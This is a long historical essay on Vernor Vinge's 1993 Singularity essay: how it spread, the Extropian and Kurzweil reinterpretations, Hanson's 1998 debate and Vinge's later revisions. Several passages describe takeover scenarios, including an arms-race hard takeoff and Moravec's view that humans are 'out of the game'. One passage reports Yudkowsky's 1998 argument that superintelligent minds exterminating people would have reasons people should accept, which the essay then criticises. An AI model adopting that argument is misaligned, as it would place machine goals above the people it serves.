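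The older alternative is bacteria, which pass genes directly to one another, even between very different types. They compete and consume each other, but the losers often contribute genes to later solutions. Vinge described bacteria together as a library of some four billion years of solutions. For example, when oxygen filled the atmosphere almost two billion years ago, it drove the bacteria that could not tolerate it off the open surface, but their ways of living survived elsewhere. Doctors see the effects of this gene sharing when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic.

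The newer alternative is the business corporation. When companies compete, some fail, but very few of the participants die, and other firms can use what the losers knew. Companies can also merge, split and change size, which bacteria cannot do in the same way. Vinge imagined a post-human network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, whose boundaries constantly shifted. Competition there would be "more a sharing in which the losers continue to participate". He admitted that this world would still be frightening because it would undermine the persistent self, but he thought it "need not be a cruel world".

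Vinge had tried out the bacterial comparison on the engineers in Ohio. When Moravec described in the closing panel how automated companies would compete, Vinge replied that there were several styles of Darwinism. He said that bacteria share their successes, so their competition would not look much like what animals expect.

Both models leave the survival of the individual in doubt. Among bacteria, genes survive more reliably than the cells that carried them. A company's employees survive its collapse because they have lives outside it, but an absorbed mind might have none. In either case, knowledge lasts, which is close to what Vinge promised in 1993 when he wrote that knowledge, memory and thought "need never be lost". That is little comfort to someone who wants to go on living, not merely to have their ideas preserved. Unaltered people would gain even less, since the sharing takes place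 among minds inside the network, and the comparison with animals remains more relevant to them.

### A race between two governments

The 1996 essay assumes that superhuman minds have time to settle into a system of this kind. In his 1998 replies, Vinge described a case in which they would not. He feared that the 1990s would later look like a short and "blissfully ignorant" period, and he still thought someone might use weapons of mass destruction. Yet he agreed with Sandberg that such destruction would probably do little to slow technical progress. In the 1983 *Omni* piece, by contrast, he had relied on a nuclear war to hold progress back.

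Vinge thought a hard takeoff during an arms race would be one of the few really deadly developments. In his scenario, two nations each have a military programme to build a superhuman mind, and each believes that whoever finishes first wins for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology. As both near the goal, the race comes down to its final hours, and they take "very big chances". He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

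Spying on a rival helps when both sides have agreed to pause, but in this story neither has stopped, so each side learns only how little time it has left. The side that is behind would then have the strongest motive to switch on an untested system. The scenario also removes the freedom to set good initial conditions, which was Vinge's main hope for steering the Singularity, because frightened people would be making the last choices in a hurry.

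### Moravec and Yudkowsky

Moravec was much calmer about the end of the human era. In the paper that NASA printed beside Vinge's, he predicted that after about 2050 robots could replace people in every essential task. Production would move into space, and wealth from there would support the Earth as a nature preserve. "Meek humans would inherit the earth", he wrote, while machines expanded into the rest of the universe. He regarded this as natural because humans pass on culture as well as genes, and intelligent robots, "the children of our minds", would carry on the culture without the genes.

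Moravec described a way for anyone disappointed to hear about the machines' discoveries in baby talk to join the machines. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. Once the patient is satisfied with the program, it takes over, and the surgeon removes the layer and moves on to the next. Eventually the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one with a speed control for thought. The patient then adds memory and turns down boredom to work on longer problems. When friends complain that the patient has become more like a machine than a human, Moravec comments, "That's life."

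This change led Vinge to ask about fellow-feeling, but Moravec gives it only two words. He was less reassuring in a workshop on the second day, where he argued that a copied human in a world of computer minds would be like someone in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. The human would have to pay for computing time and would save money by dropping the simulated body, then the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, and finally the inner habits of thought. The result might think with wonderful clarity, but no one could still call it human. In Moravec's argument, ordinary market pressure would cause this without any cruelty by the machines.

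His audience challenged the assumption that the machines would remain competitive. According to the workshop notes, people asked whether practically immortal minds would keep a survival instinct, and whether humans would end up as pets or livestock. Moravec thought the drive would be left over from designers who had built the machines to win markets. Vinge partly agreed in the closing panel, saying that the makers of the first successful robots would probably have a motive to make them competitive. When Moravec said that the machines' purpose would be to compete against each other, Vinge pointed out that Moravec had not said they would compete against humans. Moravec answered, "No, we are out of the game."

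Vinge was not sure that superhuman minds would leave people alone even then. In 1998 he supposed that they might prefer other places, such as the surface of a neutron star, where information could move faster, but that second-rate and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck on Earth with us.

Yudkowsky went further than Moravec in his contribution to the 1998 debate. He declared that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity", and that if it came to a choice he would side with the new minds. His argument ran as follows:

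1. Questions about what is good have true answers.
2. More intelligent minds are better at finding these answers, more likely to be influenced by them and better able to act on them.
3. If such minds exterminated people, they would have reasons that those people would accept if they were equally intelligent.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. A mind could work out exactly what people call good and have no interest in bringing it about. Bostrom's example from the same debate, a superintelligence that wanted only park benches, is such a mind. Yudkowsky did consider that the first step might be false, and wrote that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality depends on the observer. He also claimed that the Singularity was practically unavoidable, which gave people little reason to spend time on the question.

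### Religion in technical dress

Several participants in the 1998 debate thought the idea of the Singularity resembled religion. Brin placed it in a long tradition of hopes for a higher state of being, and called the kind that relies on knowledge and skill "techno-transcendentalism". His earlier examples of it included Marxism, eugenics, the enthusiasm for nuclear power in the 1950s and the plans for space colonies in the 1970s. He noticed that such dreams often came with contempt for contemporary society. Max More wrote that the idea combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and that an idea with so much appeal needed careful examination.

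Brin still thought a singularity very likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". Weapons were spreading so quickly, he argued, that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save humanity. Humanity's need for wisdom, though a good reason to hope for it, is weak evidence that it will come. Vinge replied that he found self-destruction quite plausible.

Scholars of religion later developed the comparison. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, lists three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular science books on robotics and AI, mainly those of Moravec and Kurzweil. Geraci and Robinson say the two writers' claims borrow their structure from texts such as the Book of Revelation. In *Engineering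 Prophecies*, Geraci treats Moravec's books as prophecies and doubts that unveiling a new gadget does more than such writing to bring about the future the books describe. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, still cites Geraci when describing a dream in which technology repairs a broken world and frees the mind from the body.

The description fits Vinge less well than Moravec. Vinge's "place unending" is a heavenly new world, and the minds in it are transformed. But his essay shows little alienation from the present world, and he would have been more comfortable if the Singularity were further off. Apocalyptic writers also expect God to defeat evil and save the righteous, whereas Vinge promised no victory for anyone and thought extinction possible. He comes closest to invoking destiny when he writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Even there he gives a worldly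 reason, competition, and he also describes signs that would show the Singularity was not going to happen.

Scholars have also disputed this reading. Geraci and Robinson report Noreen Herzfeld's view that advocates of a digital afterlife are at odds with most of what Christianity promises. In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, Ali argues that considering race together with religion reveals shortcomings in Geraci's account.

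Even an exact resemblance to religious prophecy would not show that Vinge was wrong. A warning about nuclear war also resembles a prophecy of the end of the world, and nuclear missiles exist. But the resemblance is a reason to suspect that people will accept weak evidence for a conclusion they already long for or dread. Vinge accepted this about himself, writing in his reply to Brin that he suspected he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". He added that any thinker who denies having a bias is "at least self-deceiving". When another participant, Peter McCluskey, suggested calling the event "the transcendence", Vinge liked the name, though he thought its religious associations were perhaps its greatest weakness.

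He was equally careful with Yudkowsky, whose comments he read with "great emotional resonance". Yudkowsky had claimed that the Singularity was both good and inevitable, and Vinge wrote that this combination had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not they were true. His own essay makes a milder version of the claim, arguing that nobody can prevent the Singularity and describing how wonderful it might be, though it also describes the dangers. Vinge added that the combination is sometimes correct, and that people should compare events with the scenarios they had imagined. People can already check his dates this way, but not his doubts about fellow-feeling, because no mind has yet grown enough to look back on what it was.

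## How did the essay spread in the 1990s?

NASA published the essay in the symposium's proceedings in 1993, but many people who later argued about it probably read it as a magazine article or a file on the internet. Some already knew the idea from Vinge's fiction, and several used the word "Singularity" to mean something different from what Vinge meant.

### The panel in Westlake

The fullest record of the first audience's response is the transcript of the closing panel, which NASA printed near the end of the volume. It mainly shows the questions that Landis, the moderator, chose from those participants had written down. Much of the session was about virtual reality, exaggerated colours in pictures of planets, and how the United States funds research. None of the panellists used the word "singularity", but two note-takers at smaller sessions wrote it down, both in quotation marks.

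One question concerned the essay's central step: how can an intelligent being design an algorithm more intelligent than itself? Vinge replied that it cannot, if "design" means understanding the result as well as one understands a cabinet one has built. But he said that people working on the largest computer systems had begun to work more loosely, letting existing tools generate partial solutions, using other tools and gut feeling to discard the poor ones, and doing more of whatever worked. He added that they would not understand the resulting creature, even if it were only as intelligent as a human, just as parents do not fully understand their children.

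Moravec supported him with an example from robotics. In the 1970s, programmers wrote robot vision programs by hand and adjusted a few settings at the end. By 1993 computers were about a hundred times faster, and the programs that worked best had several thousand settings, which an outer program kept adjusting until performance stopped improving. Developers train neural networks in a similar way today. Vinge's essay doesn't describe this method, apart from his joke about researchers tweaking parameters.

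Landis then asked why such programs would become smarter than people and not merely faster. Moravec thought speed was enough. He argued that a person with enough paper and pencils can tackle a problem of almost any size, but only within a limited time, so a faster mind can handle bigger problems. Krueger agreed that people mostly test intelligence by speed. Landis answered that relativity would have been an impressive discovery even if Einstein had taken fifty years over it. Vinge took no part in this exchange, although he had drawn the same distinction in his paper.

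Someone in the audience asked how people would recognise a higher intelligence, and what they would do about it. "We would kill it," Krueger said. An audience member compared people to a rose bush, which cannot understand the intelligence of the deer eating it.

Stoker asked whether anyone wanted such a future, but the other speakers mostly discussed whether a machine could be more intelligent than its makers. Nobody on the panel disputed Vinge's dates. The transcript does not show whether the engineers accepted them or did not take them seriously enough to argue.

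### The magazine version

The essay reached a wider public in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, a Californian magazine about tools and ideas, which grew out of Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*. The headnote describes the magazine text as "slightly changed". This version is shorter but makes the same argument.

| Passage | Symposium version | Magazine version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | An abstract with the thirty-year forecast | Starts with the first section |
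| The break in history | "our models must be discarded" | "our old models must be discarded" |
| Speed of the change | Cites Greg Bear's "Blood Music" | No story cited |
| Laws against thinking machines | Recalls those in *Dune* | Goes straight to competition |
| Rules built into a machine | Adds praise for Asimov's dream | Keeps only the objection |
| Spread of new ideas | Vinge's own ideas now take eighteen months | Only the general claim |
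| Value of the Internet | Usenet's "group mind" keeps systems running | No mention of Usenet |
| An immortal mind that never grows | Cites a Larry Niven story | Keeps only the image of the tape loop |

Most of the cuts remove passages about science fiction. Magazine readers still learned that writers of hard science fiction had felt the change first, but not which stories showed it. The argument they read was supported by Ulam, Good, Moravec, Minsky and Drexler, and may have looked more like science and less like a novelist writing about his trade. Vinge or his editor may have made the cuts only to save space.

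The abstract's absence from the magazine version had more effect on what people remember. The abstract contains the two most quoted sentences, about the thirty-year forecast and the end of the human era. The magazine text keeps the forecast and the range from 2005 to 2030, but opens more calmly, with the remark that accelerating progress has been the central feature of the century. The famous sentences therefore spread through copies of the symposium version, such as the one in Vinge, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Broderick opened his comment for Hanson's 1998 debate with them.

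### Free copies

Vinge attached a notice to the article that let anyone reproduce it for noncommercial purposes, provided they copied all of it, including the notice. A paper in a NASA volume would normally have reached mainly people with access to a technical library, and few people would have seen a magazine article after the next issue appeared. Because of the notice, anyone with server space could keep the essay available.

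People were supposed to copy the whole text, so the forecast also circulated with its qualifications, including a section on how the Singularity might never happen and Vinge's doubts about whether intelligence amplification would be safe. Both versions of the essay circulated, and a copy of the magazine text is on a server of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec worked.

Anders Sandberg gathered many of the early links on a page of his transhumanist website. Its contents show that he was still adding to it in 1998 or later. He linked to two copies of Vinge's article, notes on one of Vinge's talks, a 1994 article called "Teknologisk Singularitet" in the magazine *Gateavisa*, a play-by-email game, and a discussion from sci.nanotech, a Usenet group on nanotechnology.

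Somebody may well have also posted the whole essay to Usenet, since the notice allowed it and the symposium's organisers had advertised there. The surviving web copies do not show when they first went online, so it is unclear from them how quickly the essay spread. It is easier to date its spread from what people wrote about it.

### The Extropians

The Extropians took up the idea most eagerly. Max More and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and later founded the Extropy Institute. By November 1992 the group also had an email list, which became the main place for arguments about the Singularity.

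"Extropy" was Bell's word for the forces that oppose entropy, the tendency of things to run down. More defined an Extropian as someone who seeks to overcome human limits and live indefinitely long. The Observer (1995) described the movement as a philosophy and a lifestyle, with T-shirts, a handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!" It drew on Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, Nietzsche, comic books and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Some members took new names, including More, formerly Max O'Connor, and another who called himself Mark Plus.

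More also collected the group's coinages in a lexicon, which he last properly updated in 1994. More (2001) is a lightly edited reissue. His entry for "Singularity" describes a point or short period when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously", so that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond it. In his account, nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI and perhaps uploading drive this acceleration. He credits the term to Vinge and dates it to 1986, the year *Marooned in Realtime* was published.

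The date suggests that the Extropians got the word from Vinge's novel before he wrote the essay. In More's entry, the Singularity comes from faster development of several kinds and "we" are still guiding events when it arrives, whereas Vinge thought that minds greater than ours would cause it and that humans would then stop leading events. The lexicon also defines "disasterbation" as idle fantasy about catastrophes without considering how likely or preventable they are. People who had a mocking word for that habit were more likely to welcome Vinge's hopes than his fears, although More and several others on the list became some of his most careful critics.

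*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, had two entries on the Singularity, one on what it is and one on when it would occur. According to Sandberg, the FAQ defined it as the time when technological development will be at its fastest. Every growth process that eventually slows down, including the S-shaped curves that Millis described to the engineers in Ohio, has such a moment, so a Singularity in this sense could occur without any superhuman mind.

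People usually credit the word "Singularitarian", for someone who believes in the Singularity, to Mark Plus and date it to 1991. More's lexicon makes that date plausible but does not confirm it. In it, More credits Plus with another coinage from June 1991, "evoluture", meaning an organism that evolved and was not created. But in 2001 More named "singularitarian" among the obvious terms he had not yet added.

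### Stiegler and other writers

Readers of *Analog* had also seen the word before the essay. In Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", which the magazine published in April 1989, a man asks a woman whether she has ever heard of Singularity. In the passage quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he describes it as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up "will overwhelm us". The printed text mistakenly credits the idea to two people, "Vernor and Vinge".

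The woman in Stiegler's story would rather live quietly near her mountain. Over a very long life she accepts one useful technology after another, each a small step from the last, until she has become far more than human. This resembles what Vinge later called a soft takeoff. A character in the story defines the Singularity by the speed of change and does not mention superhuman minds, so this looser meaning was in print four years before Vinge published his own definition in full.

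By the spring of 1994, enthusiasm for the idea was common enough that a writer in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* mocked it as an illness. Sufferers talked excitedly about the Singularity and saw no point in working in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics, which they found boring, or genetic engineering, which they considered obsolete. The writer assumed that readers had met such people. The piece appeared only months after the magazine version of Vinge's essay, but the idea had been circulating for years, so it does not prove that the essay inspired their enthusiasm.

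In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* (1996), one speaker promises that people will control the Singularity just as they learned to control fire, lightning and nuclear energy. Vinge had argued that nobody could control it once it began, so by 1996 a novelist could use his word for the opposite view.

### Yudkowsky packages the idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was seventeen in the autumn of 1996, was the idea's most energetic promoter on the Extropians' list. That year he published a web essay, "Staring into the Singularity", which starts from the doubling of computer speed, an idea he was then defending against Hanson. Sandberg describes the essay on his link page as "dramatic, original and somewhat irritating".

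In a message of 30 November 1996, Yudkowsky recalled that he first came across the idea of the singularity in Vinge's postscript to "Bookworm, Run!", the story about the chimpanzee, rather than in the 1993 essay. He probably read the postscript in the 1987 collection.

The message was part of a plan for a form letter explaining the Singularity to the public. Yudkowsky's outline began with the claim that computers double in power every two subjective years, because it was the easiest argument to understand and would catch people's attention. Recursive intelligence amplification came second. He told his collaborators to avoid the word "Extropian" unless they needed it, since they were selling the idea and not "the cult phenomenon". Their sole goal was for the idea to "infect a majority of the human race ASAP".

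Damien Sullivan answered the next day under the name "Twirlip of Greymist", a reference to an alien in *A Fire Upon the Deep* that sends odd messages across a galactic network. He thought the easiest argument was also the easiest to doubt, and that nobody had settled whether any amplification of intelligence had yet occurred, let alone whether it could reinforce itself. He asked how peasants in Bangladesh and Africa were supposed to get the message. He also suspected that the strong concept of the Singularity was more cultish than Extropianism.

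Sullivan noticed that the argument's purpose had changed. Vinge had written for engineers and magazine readers and asked whether the Singularity could be avoided or guided. Yudkowsky wanted as many people as possible to adopt the idea quickly, and he chose arguments partly for their effect.

Yudkowsky went on to build a movement and asked Mark Plus for permission to use the word "Singularitarian". *The Singularitarian Principles* defines a Singularitarian as a friend of the Singularity and lists shaping the community "by shaping the meme" as one of its purposes. Yudkowsky's definition requires activism, whereas someone could believe everything in Vinge's essay and want to prevent the Singularity.

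### Broderick's *The Spike*

The Australian writer Damien Broderick published a book on the subject, *The Spike*, in 1997. The title refers to a graph on which progress shoots upwards. He wrote that an upheaval "unprecedented in human history" was expected around 2050, or perhaps even 2030, the end of Vinge's range.

Broderick questioned Vinge directly for the book, and later cited both *Marooned in Realtime* and the essay as sources for what he had called the Spike. But there he credits Vinge with proposing that "exponentially accelerating science and technology" are rushing people into a Singularity. Vinge did expect technology to accelerate, but he saw this mainly as the means of producing superhuman minds.

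The idea was also returning to fiction. In July 1997 Rick Knight, a member of the Extropians' list, asked for a glossary of Singularity terms as research for a story. Sandberg pointed Knight to his own collection and suggested terms including "technosphere", "hive computing", "exoselves" and "now shock".

### Hanson's debate of 1998

By the summer of 1998, people had been discussing the Singularity on the list for several years without settling much. Hanson thought the conversations ranged too widely to examine any one claim properly, so he organised a discussion of a single author. He chose Vinge as the person most associated with the word.

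Hanson invited 34 people, including himself, to write up to 1,500 words each. Vinge had drawn on the work of six of them in the essay: Good, Stent, Drexler, Minsky, Moravec and Freeman Dyson. The list also included the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, the physicist Frank Tipler, the science fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, and many of the Extropians' regular contributors. Thirteen people, including Hanson, sent comments.

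On 17 August, Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, opened the next stage to everyone on the list. Vinge would first answer the thirteen comments in writing, then join the commentators and anyone else interested in two weeks of open discussion. On 2 September, Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, fixed the dates and asked people to put "singularity" in the subject line so that participants from outside the list would receive the right messages. He also passed on Vinge's warning that teaching might make him "slow and/or brief".

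The discussion began on 6 September. The next day, in *Singularity discussion has begun*, Hanson (1998) said he would both edit and participate, and hoped for more depth than earlier conversations had reached. Four days later, he complained that his success had been limited because "many prefer to talk about their own concept". He told Yudkowsky that people discussing his analysis spent more time trying to understand Yudkowsky's singularity than Vinge's. He added that he would be content with a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis.

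Yudkowsky rejected the premise. He wrote that Hanson had asked about Vinge's concept, while he himself was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity", a real event that would happen to a civilisation whatever anyone thought about it. He saw Vinge as "the person who noticed it", not its inventor. He therefore considered anyone's evidence relevant and thought nobody needed Vinge, who was busy, to defend every point.

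Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different debates. If the Singularity is a coming event, people can correct Vinge's description of it, as astronomers correct an early estimate of a comet's path. But astronomers can all observe the same comet. People who disagree about whether the Singularity consists of superhuman minds, very fast change or an unpredictable future have nothing similar to check their descriptions against, and they can easily assume they agree. Hanson's method at least settled what the words referred to.

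Vinge had met the same difficulty. In a message that Hanson forwarded on 16 September, he wrote that past discussions of his work had "more often than not spread out to things quite different". The debate closed on 19 September, and two days later Hanson thanked everyone and hoped that it had "helped somewhat" to clarify the state of the question. His record includes fifteen selected posts by eight people from the open discussion. Two are by Vinge (Finney et al.) and four are by Hanson, the most of anyone.

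The magazine, which had moved to the web, then published the comments, Vinge's replies and the selection. In its announcement, Extropy Online asked whether the world's development would become infinitely fast around 2030 or "just" speed up beyond human comprehension. Vinge's Singularity did not require anything infinite, and neither option mentions superhuman intelligence.

The exercise was still the most thorough test the essay received in the 1990s. An anthology of transhumanist writing later reprinted the essay with the contributions of eight commentators.

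### Kurzweil's Singularity

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for his work on machines that read text aloud and recognise speech, brought the word "singularity" to a much larger public. He republished the essay on his website, in a version usually dated 2001. The version on a site that collects Kurzweil's writings is titled "What is the Singularity?", originally the heading of Vinge's first section. The site's editors date it 30 March 1993, the day of the talk, and describe it as an academic paper from San Diego State University's mathematics department.

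Their introduction says Vinge argued that creating superhuman *artificial* intelligence would end the human era. It leaves out the three routes that start from human minds, including intelligence amplification, which Vinge had asked his audience to take more seriously.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) discusses Vinge but defines the singularity differently, as a future period when technology changes so quickly, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil argues that each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next, so the rate of progress roughly doubles every decade. He estimates that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. After ten doublings, progress would be about a thousand times as fast, so a single decade at that speed would equal some 10,000 years of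 progress at the 2000 rate, and the earlier decades would account for the rest.

An exponential curve has no special point, because it multiplies by the same factor every decade, so Kurzweil had to choose a date by another standard. He chose 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in one year to be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing.

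Kurzweil also expected computers to reach human level by 2029. Vinge defined the Singularity as the arrival of superhuman minds, which he thought would follow human-level machines very quickly. By that definition, Kurzweil's forecast would put the Singularity around 2030, just inside Vinge's range. Kurzweil instead placed it about fifteen years later, when he thought the growth curve would reach an overwhelming height. He thus defined the Singularity by the trend that Vinge had used only to estimate its date.

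This change helped the idea spread, because a chart of falling computer prices is easier to show to an audience than a mind that nobody can imagine. It also lets a speaker describe in detail the decades after human-level AI, where Vinge saw an opaque wall. Kurzweil made the prospect more personal too. One of his chapters is titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", and he used the word to mean someone who has understood the Singularity and thought about what it means for their own life. Yudkowsky had wanted Singularitarians to work to bring it about.

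Stiegler's character and the Extropians' lexicon had already shifted the meaning of "Singularity" towards speed of change before Kurzweil, but his book attached the word to his own name. In April 2011 a writer in *The New Yorker* described the moment when artificial intelligence becomes as strong as humankind as what Kurzweil "calls 'the Singularity'", in a passage that does not mention Vinge. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines the Singularity both as the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society and, more narrowly, as the point at which artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence.

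## How did Vinge revise his view after 1993?

By September 1998 Vinge claimed much less than he had in his 1993 essay. He still held that superhuman intelligence could plausibly appear soon and that later progress would be harder to understand. He treated everything else, including the speed of the change and the fate of humans, as scenarios that could contradict one another. For planning, he sorted these scenarios into three groups: no Singularity, or none that anyone would recognise; a hard takeoff; and a soft takeoff.

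Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff through finely distributed systems first among the possible outcomes. His ranking, dated 15 September, is among the emails of Finney and colleagues.

Finely distributed systems are networks of very many small computers, most of them inside ordinary objects. The 1993 essay gave them one sentence, suggesting that people's artifacts as a whole might seem to wake up. Vinge now listed them first because, he wrote, their development since then had impressed him a lot. None of the four outcomes he named was a separate artificial mind, although he noted that AI carried a high possibility of a hard takeoff. He agreed that intelligence amplification (IA) might develop slowly, but thought it could then become explosive, or "sneak up on us" from research that seemed irrelevant to the public. He gave no probabilities, so he may have thought even the first outcome fairly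 unlikely.

### Murphy's Counterpoint

In the essay, Vinge worried most that hardware would stall far short of the brain. In his 1998 replies to critics, he thought the most likely obstacle was the difficulty of organising very large programs. If software improved only with the logarithm of hardware power, as Murphy's Counterpoint holds, the exponential hardware growth on which he had based his predicted date for the singularity would produce only linear growth in computers' abilities.

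Vinge called his wording of the law "a bungle" because it gave no way to measure the effectiveness of software. Without one, nobody can test the law, so it describes a pattern of failure more than it explains it.

In this scenario, the Y2K problem (the fear that programs which stored years as two digits would fail in 2000) was the first famous example of large systems being "nibbled to death by rats". But Vinge thought software disasters were a poor warning sign, because some would happen on the way to the Singularity too. He preferred to watch how people wrote programs. If they kept to deterministic "software engineering", in which programmers specify each step, he would bet on this scenario. If they began getting results from powerful hardware with non-deterministic methods borrowed from biology, the Singularity was probably coming. In that case, he wrote, the most powerful systems might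 best be described in animal terms "ten or fifteen years from now" (2008 to 2013).

He expected people to trust such systems with their lives if the systems were large enough, because people had already trusted animals, and he cited the film dog Lassie. His other signs were economic. The best research organisations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers, and some people would permanently lose work to machines without new kinds of jobs appearing elsewhere.

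### The 2003 comments

Ten years after the symposium, Vinge added comments to the essay, very probably for *Whole Earth*, the successor of the magazine that had carried it in 1993. According to a message on an email list in December 2002, the magazine planned to devote an issue to the Singularity the following spring and had invited Vinge, Bruce Sterling, Cory Doctorow and Jaron Lanier, among others. The 2013 anthology that reprints the comments does not name the magazine, and it runs most of them into the original text without marking them, so readers can easily mistake Vinge's 2003 views for part of the 1993 essay.

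Vinge kept his range of 2005 to 2030, which was by then about to begin. Giving specific years had been useful, because in his 1996 essay he again wrote that computers would probably attain superhuman power "within the next thirty years", which moved the deadline from 2023 to 2026.

Most of what Vinge added, including Murphy's Counterpoint, came from the 1998 debate. He considered progress with large software projects and progress in applying biological models to massively parallel networks to be among the most important trends to watch. He imagined that people might one day "teach" machines, or raise them as embryos, instead of writing their programs.

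He also added the distinction between hard and soft takeoffs, and suggested that foresight might matter only in a soft one. He defined the two loosely, and his limits changed. In 2003 he described a hard takeoff as taking "a few hundred hours", roughly two weeks, and a soft one as taking decades or more than a century. The limits he gave in 2005 were shorter for both. Under either set of limits, a transition lasting six months is neither hard nor soft, although it would leave governments some time to act.

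After rereading Good's 1965 paper, Vinge wrote in another comment that it was even more insightful than the passage he had quoted, because Good had already proposed chess teams of the kind Vinge recommended in 1993. He added that the former world champion Garry Kasparov had since developed such matches.

Vinge became less sure what an awakened network would be. He asked whether humanity and its technology would be self-aware if they became a single compound creature, and suggested that intelligence perhaps needs self-awareness only within a limited range of sizes. The 1993 essay had described networks that "wake up", but this suggestion allowed for a superhuman mind that was never self-aware.

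### Networks of small devices

In April 2005 Vinge spoke to a conference of USENIX, an association of computer systems specialists. His first advice, in Vinge (2005), *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, was not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. His 1993 essay had based its date for the singularity on such a trend. He now used the hardware trend to generate several possible futures, each with its own symptoms.

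If the curve collapsed, computers would disappear. Almost everything had come to depend on semiconductor chips, and some were so alike that a single threat, such as an electromagnetic pulse, might destroy many at once. Vinge suggested encouraging hobbyists who built devices without semiconductors. He said this would not save many lives, but "it might save civilization". If the curve levelled off, programmers would spend their careers digging through old code. The signs would be increasingly bloated software that brought less and less benefit, and enormous failed projects. If the curve continued for long enough, the Singularity would follow. A fourth scenario, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", needed only a few more years of better hardware and some "malignant" improvements in software.

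Vinge called the Singularity the most likely "of the non-disasters", and he repeated the phrase in similar forms for years afterwards. The phrase only ranks the Singularity above other futures in which civilisation survives. It doesn't give the probability that civilisation will survive, or that the Singularity will happen if it does. In his talk that September, Vinge said outright that the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing".

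The USENIX talk describes the network that Vinge had ranked first in 1998. Every object would be able to identify and locate itself and communicate with nearby objects, and through them with the rest of the world. His slogan was that reality should be "its own database". A warehouse today keeps a record of where each box ought to be, and the record is sometimes wrong. If each box could report its own location, the warehouse wouldn't need the record.

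Vinge divided the software of such a world into three kinds: small programs that programmers could prove correct, programs they could engineer step by step, and "Mongo Projects", which people wanted but could not specify, though they were sure they would recognize success. For Mongo Projects, he expected programming to become an exercise in evolution, embryology, teaching or sociology. The resulting programs would waste far more computing power than those of the most careless programmers of 2005, and the source of the waste would be hard to find.

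In September he made his most favourable case for IA. In 1993 he had concluded only that it offered more options. He now argued that it might let researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached, and let very large numbers of thoughtful people watch over them. IA might not slow the transition, but it could make the transition less blind. His friend Mike Gannis objected that amplified humans would bring their violent evolutionary past with them, and Vinge accepted that this was a real danger. In response, he proposed encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military work, and sharing the benefits as widely as possible. He considered humanity as a whole to be "a greater-than-human source of wisdom" already.

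In Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* (2006), people wear computers and live among networked objects, and the secret police use ubiquitous law enforcement to keep up with hackers. His earlier novels had kept superhuman minds out of the story with time-stopping bubbles or changes in the laws of nature. *Rainbows End* needed neither because it is set in the run-up to the Singularity. By Vinge's own account, it offers only ambiguous evidence of players who are beginning to exceed human limits.

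### If the Singularity does not happen

On 15 February 2007 Vinge gave a talk to the Long Now Foundation. In his notes, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he wrote that the Singularity was still the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He then asked what a very long human future might look like without it.

He called the period in which the hopes for AI would fade the "Age of Failed Dreams", and described it as a chain of causes:

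1. Companies try to write software that uses ever more powerful hardware, and the projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it.
2. Attempts at total automation fail spectacularly. Human controllers occasionally direct aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system might bring a dozen to the same point.
3. Since nobody can make good use of faster chips, demand falls and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law fails without having met any obvious physical barrier.
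4. Research on new materials, which depends on better computers, stagnates too.

Simple and regular hardware, such as data storage, would stop improving last. People would have superb entertainment and huge databases, but no software able to make good use of them. Vinge pictured old people in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where the Singularity was.

In 1993 he had expected hardware to stall because engineers could not automate its design. In the 2007 version, the cause is a lack of customers, which is easier to check because companies publish their sales. The third step is also the weakest, since it would not happen if somebody found a kind of program that was simple to write and could make good use of any amount of computing power.

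Vinge then described three ways in which history might continue, and drew them as graphs of technology against population, leaving time out.

- **A Return to MADness.** Rival states again rely on mutual assured destruction, the threat of total nuclear retaliation. Vinge thought people had forgotten how narrow an escape the years from 1970 to 1990 had been. He regarded environmental stress as a likely trigger, and warned that planning of this kind steadily raises the damage that each side considers acceptable.
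- **The Golden Age.** The population declines peacefully and everyone reaches a high standard of living. Vinge saw hopeful signs in the internet, and in how fast people change when they have "hope, information, and communication". He recommended research into extending healthy life, because people who expect to be around in 500 years will plan for them.
- **The Wheel of Time.** Natural or man-made disasters bring civilisation down repeatedly, and it recovers each time. He feared this was much more plausible than the Golden Age, and said that nobody knew how deep the falls would be or how long they would last. The worst could kill everyone.

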